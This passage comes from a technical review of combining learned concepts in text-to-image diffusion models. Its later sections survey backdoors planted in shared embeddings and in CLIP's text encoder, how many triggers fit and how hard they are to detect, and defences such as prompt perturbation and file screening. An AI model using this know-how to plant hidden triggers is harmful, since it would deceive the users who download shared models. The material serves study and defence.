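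Tunanyan and colleagues left the model unchanged and corrected the encoded prompt before denoising. If $f_c$ is the encoder's output for a concept and $f_i$ its output at position $i$, their correction is

$$f_c\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)f_c+\alpha\sum_i w_{ci}\,\Phi(f_c\odot f_i)\odot f_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\Phi$ sets small products to zero and rescales the rest, $w_{ci}$ excludes positions far from the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The correction collects information about the pot from similar positions, including padding, and returns it to the word "pot". Padding can contain information about both concepts, so the correction might also bring in some of the wrong one. The threshold and the distance limit should reduce this risk.

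The version of the method for learned subjects gives NeTI a separate embedding for each subject and adds a contrastive loss to keep the embeddings apart. The first denoising steps use ordinary words to settle the layout, and later steps replace those words with the learned embeddings. The sample pictures look better than those from Custom Diffusion, but there are no scores, so it is hard to tell how reliable the improvement is.

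### Keeping the subjects apart in the picture

A second method from Tunanyan and colleagues suppresses overlapping contributions from different tokens. It smooths the attention maps of the chosen tokens, finds the strongest token at each location and reduces the others there. In one example, the token for "bear" had drawn attention in the wolf's region and produced a hybrid, and suppressing it there gave a proper wolf. The evidence is again sample pictures.

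Lim and colleagues provide numbers for a similar idea. During the first ten denoising steps, they adjust the noisy image until the attention maps of the subjects differ enough. They then assign each token its most strongly attended region and block the other subjects' tokens there. They tested this with the value-only LoRAs described above:

| Method | Two objects present | Three objects present |
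|---|---|---|
| Value-only LoRAs | 55.0% | 1.2% |
| With separated attention maps | 82.5% | 2.6% |
| With fixed regions as well | 90.2% | 34.4% |

The learned subjects were the same in all three rows, so overlapping attention must have caused many of the failures with two objects. With three objects, about two thirds of the images still lacked something.

*MultiCompose* gives each subject its own prompt. It uses ordinary words for the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and then finds each subject in the rough picture. From there, it denoises each region with only that subject's prompt and weights. Its score for correctly placed attributes was 0.627, compared with 0.497 when all regions used one shared prompt. A combined penalty for leaked, altered and missing attributes fell from 0.605 to 0.392.

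Giving each subject its own region and prompt does not resolve the conflict between likeness and editability. The learned token still had to stay close to its class word. Without the loss term that keeps it there, the attribute score fell from 0.627 to 0.444, while the identity score rose slightly, from 0.774 to 0.789. The spaniel would still look right, but it would often lack its hat.

### Learning two concepts together

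Custom Diffusion trains a new token for each concept together with the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which make up about 3% of the model's weights. The learned token goes in front of a class word, as in "S2 dog", so the ordinary word still contributes its meaning and its compact attention map.

For two concepts, Kumari and colleagues either trained on both sets of photographs at once or trained two models separately and merged them. The merge looks for one matrix $W$ that solves

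$$\min_W\;\big\lVert WC_{\text{reg}}^{T}-W_0C_{\text{reg}}^{T}\big\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad WC^{T}=V$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $C_{\text{reg}}$ contains the encoded words of about 1,000 ordinary captions, $C$ contains the encoded words of the captions for the new concepts, and $V$ contains the outputs that the separately trained models gave for the words in $C$. The merged matrix must reproduce the outputs in $V$ exactly while changing the outputs for ordinary captions as little as possible. A direct formula gives the solution, and the merge takes about two seconds.

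The merge can cover at most 768 words, because its constraint generally has a solution only if the encoded words in $C$, each a vector of 768 numbers, are linearly independent. Two concepts with nearly the same encoding but different outputs also require a large change to $W$, which would disturb ordinary prompts. Near-synonymous triggers cause the same problem in a single vector.

Kumari and colleagues tested five pairs, including a cat with a chair and a dog with a moongate (a circular garden gate), and generated 400 images for each:

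| Method | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, two separate tokens | 0.544 | 0.630 |
| DreamBooth | 0.783 | 0.695 |
| Custom Diffusion, one concept after the other | 0.797 | 0.700 |
| Custom Diffusion, merged | 0.800 | 0.695 |
| Custom Diffusion, trained together | 0.801 | 0.706 |

Textual inversion had scored 0.670 for text and 0.827 for likeness with a single concept, so adding the second token reduced both scores considerably. People preferred Custom Diffusion to textual inversion in more than 80% of choices about these pairs, both for likeness and for agreement with the prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to textual inversion, because its prompts contained only the learned tokens, without class words such as "dog".

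Merging separately trained models worked almost as well as training on the concepts jointly, so concepts do not always have to be trained together, at least when they are as different as a cat and a chair. The failures with a cat and a dog, or with two soft toys, suggest that similar subjects are harder to combine. In tests by Lim and colleagues, Custom Diffusion produced both learned objects in only 0.5% of images, so its success seems to depend heavily on the subjects and settings.

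### Forgetting and confusion

Methods that change the model's weights can also interfere with prompts that contain no second learned token. After Kumari and colleagues trained Custom Diffusion only on pictures of moongates, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced images that looked like moongates. Adding 200 ordinary pictures with similar captions to the training set largely prevented this. Textual inversion avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model's weights.

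Guo and Jin (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, studied what happens when a user adds concepts one after another and no longer has the earlier photographs. They trained SDXL on six concepts in turn, chosen from a set of 18. To measure forgetting, they compared a concept's final score with its best earlier score:

$$F_j=\max_{i<t}\,(A_{i,j}-A_{t,j})$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the CLIP image score of concept $j$ after training on concept $i$, and $t$ is the last concept. They averaged this over the concepts and did the same for text scores. They had no separate measure of confusion, and instead used sample pictures and scores for prompts that combined several concepts.

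| Method | Image score, one concept | Image score, several | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 71.1 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| DreamBooth | 73.2 | 49.8 | 6.8 |
| Custom Diffusion | 72.4 | 50.1 | 6.4 |
| ConceptGuard | 81.3 | 69.8 | 1.9 |

Textual inversion showed no forgetting, as expected when the model's weights are fixed. But its image score fell by 25.8 points when a prompt combined concepts, slightly more than the 23.4 points for DreamBooth and 22.3 for Custom Diffusion. Most of the drop on combined concepts therefore does not come from overwritten weights.

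Part of the drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect picture of two pets resembles photographs of one of them less closely than a picture of that pet alone would. ConceptGuard's score dropped by 11.5 points. Even if all of that were unavoidable, interference between tokens would still account for about 14 points of textual inversion's drop.

Guo and Jin also found that an old token can stop working properly when the model's weights change. A vector learned for the tabby may no longer produce the tabby after the model is trained on the spaniel. ConceptGuard adds a small trainable correction to each earlier vector and penalises rapid changes to the weights. It also generates new images of the earlier concepts, pastes several into one picture, and trains on the result with extra prompt vectors that link the concepts. Removing these combined pictures and prompts did the most damage, lowering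 the image score for several concepts from 69.8 to 59.3 and raising forgetting from 1.9 to 3.9.

People who share LoRAs face a similar problem when they merge them. *LILAC* (2026) points out that concepts held in one set of weights interact, so their identities can blend. To avoid this, it keeps a separate LoRA for each concept and generates the subjects in separate layers.

### Stronger encoders and newer models

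If CLIP's text encoder causes much of the confusion, a better encoder should help. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with ordinary words. They trained the image model of Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch with different text encoders, using the same 46 million pictures and the same training recipe. GPT-4o then judged how well images matched 1,600 prompts:

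| Text encoder | All prompts | Attributes | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H | 0.622 | 0.612 | 0.529 |
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.576 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.699 |
| bge-Gemma2, average of all layers | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.745 |

Replacing CLIP clearly improved how the model handled attributes. Size alone does not explain the gain, because Mistral did worse than the smaller T5 until the image model received output from all of Mistral's layers. Wang and colleagues lengthened the test prompts, and they attribute CLIP's low score partly to its 77-token limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading the whole prompt rather than from tying attributes to the right objects.

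One component of *CCG Diffusion* (2026) adds words to the prompt that specify where each object belongs. For colours, this helped about three times as much in SANA, which uses Gemma as its text encoder, as in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP. Methods that act directly on attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more. A stronger encoder can apparently use written instructions to separate two subjects, while CLIP needs more help from outside the encoder.

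These experiments did not include learned tokens. Gemma was trained on many sentences about cats and dogs but none about S1 and S2, and what it learned may not carry over to a vector far from those of ordinary words. No published study seems to have trained the same pair of subjects with several encoders and compared how often the subjects merge.

There is little evidence on how learned subjects interfere in newer models. *ConceptPrism* (2026) trains concepts separately on FLUX.1, which uses T5, with extra tokens that absorb irrelevant details of the photographs. It then merges the LoRAs and reports no interference. Its evidence is sample pictures that combine subjects with styles, which is easier than combining two pets because a style does not need its own place in the picture.

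*MORE* (2026) combines subjects from a pool of ten LoRAs and shows its results without selection. With three subjects side by side, 6 of 20 images failed because a subject was missing or the picture looked like a collage. With one large subject and one small one, 12 of 20 failed. The method assigns each subject a region, but features still leaked between the regions.

Image models that take reference photographs instead of learned tokens also mix people up. *MultiBind* (2026) measured how often such models blended the facial expressions of different people in one image. The rate was 9.4% to 13.6% for the stronger closed models, 25.5% for Hunyuan-Image-3.0-Instruct, 43.4% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and 50.2% for OmniGen2. These models have no learned vector that could cause the confusion, so better tokens alone are unlikely to eliminate it.

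## What the limits mean for backdoors and shared embeddings

Users usually get a learned token as a small file from a stranger. The file holds a name and one or more rows of numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at 768 numbers whether they will produce a toy cat, something violent, or a toy cat normally but something else when the prompt contains a certain word. Users have to rely on the description and sample pictures that the stranger provides.

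*Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) describes two ways to abuse that trust. An uploader can present a token for gory pictures as a token for a dog, or attach the wrong description to a harmless token. The researchers downloaded 500 token files from Civitai and Hugging Face, and about 40 produced sexual, violent or otherwise malicious images. They don't report how many of these the uploaders had disguised. The researchers also asked both platforms what they do about such files and got no answer.

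People still share embeddings in 2026. Civitai's Hugging Face profile lists textual inversions among the things people share on the site, and API Evangelist lists embeddings in Civitai's catalogue alongside full models and LoRAs. The site is still active, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) list new training engines and support for more models in the week to 20 November. An undated post, dbzer0's *The AI Horde now seamlessly provides all CivitAI Textual Inversions*, describes an image service that offers thousands of these embeddings on request, up to 20 in one prompt, so users never handle the files. These sources don't show how many people use embeddings, and embeddings' share of use has probably shrunk, since much of the recent work on newer models trains LoRAs instead.

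### A new word with the wrong pictures

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues turned ordinary personalisation into an attack by training a phrase on pictures that don't match it (*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, 2024). In their example, a user who types "beautiful car" gets a picture of a particular dog.

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of backdoor. A new-token backdoor uses textual inversion to add the phrase to the dictionary as a new entry with its own learned vector, leaving the image model unchanged. An existing-token backdoor uses DreamBooth, which keeps the phrase's old entries and trains the image model to respond to them differently. This second kind creates a conflict, because the model has already learned that "car" means a car. They argue that it therefore sometimes produces the dog and sometimes a car, while a new entry has no earlier meaning to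 compete with.

They tested two phrases with five kinds of object and generated 100 images for each phrase-object pair. The new-token backdoors produced the planted object in 99% to 100% of images, and the existing-token backdoors in 44% to 100%. The two types differed much more on ordinary prompts. In the table, accuracy is the share of images that show the right object, averaged over seven categories. FID measures how much a set of images differs from a reference set, here images from the original model, so lower is better.

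| Model | Accuracy | FID, dogs | FID, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| New-token backdoor | 99% | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Existing-token backdoor | 36% | 68.3 | 85.0 |

Changing a token's embedding has no effect on prompts that don't use that token, so the good result for new tokens was inevitable. It doesn't show how well a backdoor can hide inside a token that people do use. The damage from DreamBooth was avoidable, since later attacks on model weights have left most ordinary prompts intact.

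These vectors hold only the dog, so they hardly test capacity. Huang and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they always trained on six pictures but varied how many showed the dog. The others showed ordinary cars or fridges, to match the phrase.

| Dog pictures out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs generated, car phrase | 1% | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
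| Dogs generated, fridge phrase | 0% | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |

An ideal denoiser would draw dogs in proportion to their share of the training pictures, so two dog pictures out of six would give 33% dogs. Here CLIP classified only 1% or 2% of the generated images as dogs, though it had to assign each image to one of the two classes and so could not reveal blends. When nothing in the prompt separates two concepts stored in one vector, the more common one seems to displace the other almost completely. A censorship token needs its trigger words to prevent this displacement.

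### Backdoors in whole networks

A network can store far more than a single embedding vector can. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted up to 32 backdoors in CLIP's text encoder, each triggered by a different character. Some backdoors replaced the whole prompt with another description, and others changed one attribute, such as the style. The researchers trained the altered encoder to match the original on ordinary prompts and, when a trigger was present, to produce the original's output for the planted description.

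With 32 backdoors, the triggered images still reliably matched their planted descriptions. The attack only slightly reduced the encoder's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs, which had been 69.8%, and the FID of ordinary images improved. But one measure of the triggers' strength inside the encoder fell as the number of prompt-replacing backdoors grew.

Conflicts between the backdoors during training are a more plausible cause than a shortage of room. A shortage is unlikely because the encoder has about 120 million weights, or nearly 4 million per backdoor, whereas eight groups of triggers in one 1,280-number vector have 160 numbers each. Adding backdoors also didn't reduce the number of examples of each one in a training step.

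The newer experiment by Wang and colleagues, with eight simulated attackers and up to 500 links, supports this. With their own method, the share of ordinary prompts that worked fell only from 98.3% to 96.6% between 50 and 500 links. With the method of Struppek and colleagues, it fell from 91.3% to 80.8%, and with a method that edits the cross-attention layers directly, it fell from 60.1% to 22.4%. For Wang and colleagues' method, the choice of triggers mattered far more than the number of links. They normally select triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible. When they used random triggers instead, only 45.3% of ordinary prompts worked with 50 links.

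Extra links can also affect prompts close to the planted ones. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), a model trained on traffic signs showed planted content when asked for the backdoor's target class without the trigger. This happened more often as the number of planted outputs grew. Unrelated classes stayed normal, so someone who checks only unrelated prompts would miss the problem.

### A single backdoor costs very little

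Putting many triggers in one learned vector should visibly worsen its images, and in tests by Wu and colleagues, likeness to the theme did fall as the number of groups rose from two to eight. But a single trigger lowered the image score by less than the score seems to vary between training runs. Detecting such a drop takes hundreds of images and a copy of the token without the backdoor, which a buyer doesn't have, so limited capacity does not protect users against a single backdoor.

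A buyer could instead try many prompts and look for something odd. If a share $q$ of realistic prompts contains a trigger, the chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

A buyer would need to try about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 1,000. Xu and colleagues took 15 seconds to check a file by loading the model and generating one image. At that rate the search would take more than twelve hours, though keeping the model loaded would shorten it. If the file had eight triggers, each occurring in one prompt in 1,000, about 375 prompts would give the same chance of finding at least one. A longer list of triggers is harder for the vector to hold and easier for a buyer to detect, so the most worrying case is a single rare trigger.

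### Concept, censorship and watermark together

A seller might want one vector to hold the Eiffel Tower, a list of censored words and a watermark that identifies the buyer. No published study seems to have combined all three. Xu and colleagues treat censorship and watermarking as separate lines of work, and they leave combining watermarks with their detection method to future research.

A rough count suggests there is enough room. Eight groups of triggers need 80 bits, at about ten bits per target, and the longest watermark tested adds 12. The total of 92 bits is well below the roughly 400 that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from a vector of 768 numbers in a language model. But their task was easier, so the comparison shows only that the demand is modest.

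Training is a bigger concern. Feng and colleagues' watermarking loss keeps marked and unmarked images alike for ordinary prompts, but nothing in it would preserve the backdoor that produces a red teapot when the prompt contains "on fire". The backdoor might survive anyway, since it largely withstood noise 40 times as strong as the noise Feng and colleagues used to test their watermark. It therefore seems safer to train the backdoors first and add the watermark last, because thousands more training steps could move the vector much further than the watermark can tolerate.

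The watermark only needs to be readable in harmful pictures that someone would want to trace, such as one where the censorship fails and the tower burns. Flames might hide the slight changes in appearance that carry the message, so a seller would have to test the watermark on such pictures. Each buyer's copy is a slightly different vector, so test results for one copy may not hold for the others.

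### Changing the prompt

The simplest defence alters the prompt before the model reads it. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replaced words with synonyms or translations, swapped lookalike foreign letters for Latin ones and introduced small spelling errors. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with two triggers for each type of backdoor:

| Where the backdoor is | Success without defence | Success with defence |
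|---|---|---|
| Learned token | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Text encoder | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Image model | 99%, 100% | 28%, 30% |

FID on 3,000 ordinary captions improved in every case, for example from 38.0 to 31.1 for one learned token. Chew and colleagues conclude that the changes do little harm to the prompt's meaning. FID supports this only weakly, because it compares whole sets of images and does not measure whether each image follows its prompt.

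The result for learned tokens was perfect because the tests used the kind of backdoor that Huang and colleagues introduced, in which the token itself is the trigger. When the prompt is misspelled as "beautful car", the tokeniser no longer finds the planted entry, and the model draws a car. The same change would disable any learned token that a user wants. If the software leaves the token's name alone and alters only the other words, a trigger of the THEMIS kind may still work, since its protection also held up well against synonyms and misspellings in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Changing the prompt is therefore a good defence against a trigger word hidden in a downloaded model, but probably a poor one when the hidden response is in a token the user has chosen to use.

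Users can also find a hidden word directly by comparing the downloaded dictionary with CLIP's standard one, which is public. Huang and colleagues expected the search to be difficult because the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, but this comparison reveals any added or altered row. It does not help with a token that the user added on purpose.

### Detecting backdoors and bad files

Some detectors look for unusual attention maps. T2IShield, for example, relies on a pattern found in many backdoored models, where the trigger takes over the maps of the other tokens. Chew and colleagues did not find this pattern with learned tokens, so they doubt that T2IShield would detect such tokens.

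*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later detector, developed with 30 backdoored models, six for each of five attacks. Wang and colleagues tested both this detector and T2IShield on their own attack and reported F1 scores, which are high only if a detector catches most triggered prompts and raises few false alarms. T2IShield's two versions scored 8% to 32%, depending on the dataset, and the later detector's two versions scored 20% to 66%. Both detectors ran with default settings, and better tuning might have raised these scores. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses the consistency of the noise estimates over time to detect and remove backdoors.

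Xu and colleagues screen the token file without generating images. They trained a classifier on 800 files, including 300 they had made themselves, to predict what kind of thing a learned vector represents. A platform can then compare the prediction with the uploader's description. A check takes 1.5 seconds instead of 15. They report 97.8% accuracy, or 77.5% for concepts not in the training data.

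The first figure can't describe how well the method separates good files from bad ones. In the same test, it missed 20.1% of the bad files and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the good ones. If a share $\pi$ of the files is bad, those error rates give an accuracy of

$$1-0.201\,\pi-0.113\,(1-\pi)$$

which is never above 88.7%. The 97.8% probably refers to naming the right category. The error rates are also more useful to a platform. If 10 out of 1,000 uploads are bad, the method catches about eight of them and flags about 112 harmless ones. That is acceptable as a way to choose files for human review, but not for automatic deletion.

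This screening did not cover triggers. A backdoored Eiffel Tower token does represent the Eiffel Tower, so its category matches its description. The red teapot appears only when the text encoder and the denoiser combine the vector with "on fire". A classifier that is given only the vector would need many known examples to recognise such a token, if it could do so at all.

### Protective backdoors in the model

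Model providers can use backdoors for protection too. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) plants them in the weights of an image model to stop people from personalising it with pictures of a protected person. If a user fine-tunes the model on such pictures, it draws Superman instead of that person. Fine-tuning on other pictures removes the backdoor, and the model works normally.

The backdoor has to survive the user's training, so Liu and colleagues train the model on the protected pictures before release, with a loss that imitates the user's. The user's training then starts with a low loss and changes the model little, much as further training on ordinary pictures hardly affected the backdoor in THEMIS. After fine-tuning, likeness to the protected subject was 0.77 with the pre-release training and 0.94 or 0.95 without it.

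The method works much less well against textual inversion. In tests on several objects, it reduced likeness from 0.83 to 0.34 after DreamBooth, but only from 0.79 to 0.66 after textual inversion. Textual inversion leaves the protected weights unchanged and searches for a new vector of a few hundred numbers. The model can evidently still draw something close to the subject from some vectors, so training one vector can partly get around protection spread over a whole network.

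One model can hold several protective backdoors with a small loss of protection. When Liu and colleagues combined three objects from different categories, the likeness of each rose by 0.01 to 0.06, and similarity to the planted substitute fell by 0.03 to 0.05. They also protected five faces at once, all with Superman as the substitute. As they added more concepts, protection stayed stable for objects of different categories but weakened slightly for faces, so similar concepts were again harder to keep apart.

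PersGuard depends on people using the protected model. It also worked best when Liu and colleagues knew which token and prompts the user would choose. With unfamiliar wording, likeness rose from 0.24 to 0.78. Training on a wider range of tokens and prompts lowered it to 0.53.

### Advice for publishers

For an ordinary token, one vector is the best starting point. Extra vectors usually improve likeness but weaken the rest of the prompt, and training longer or keeping the vector at a normal length can provide some of the same benefit. The main exception is a token with a long censorship list, where Wu and colleagues got a better likeness with three vectors than with one. A publisher who uses several vectors needs to check what the token produces when a user deletes one. More vectors may also help platforms, because Xu and colleagues' screening method became more accurate as the number of vectors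 rose from one to six.

No experiment gives a safe maximum number of triggers. Wu and colleagues report results group by group only for tokens with up to three groups, so a publisher who wants more is relying on averages. It makes sense to put words with similar meanings in one group, give each group its own target and add one group at a time. The list is too long once ordinary pictures get worse by more than the usual variation between training runs. Publishers should also expect triggers to spread to related words. For example, a ban on "on fire" may spoil pictures for prompts that include "under a fiery sunset".

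To measure how much a backdoor degrades a token, a publisher needs a control token trained on the same pictures without triggers, from several random starts. For ordinary prompts, the image score and the text score both matter, and detecting small differences takes a few hundred images per token. For each trigger, it is best to count separately how often the model produces the assigned target, the forbidden scene or anything else. The tests should include synonyms, misspellings and translations that are not on the trigger list, as well as harmless words that should not set off the backdoor.

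A clean result also needs to come from enough images. If none of $n$ independent test images shows the forbidden scene, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That is about 3% for a hundred clean images and 0.3% for a thousand.

Liu and colleagues call for verified requests and open disclosure when providers use protective backdoors. The same should apply to tokens, because a buyer who gets an unexpected teapot can't tell a censorship measure from an attack. Disclosing the censorship reveals little, since buyers will discover it the first time they get a teapot. Censorship makes most sense for concepts whose pictures are hard to obtain, since anyone can train a new token for something like the Eiffel Tower from public photographs.
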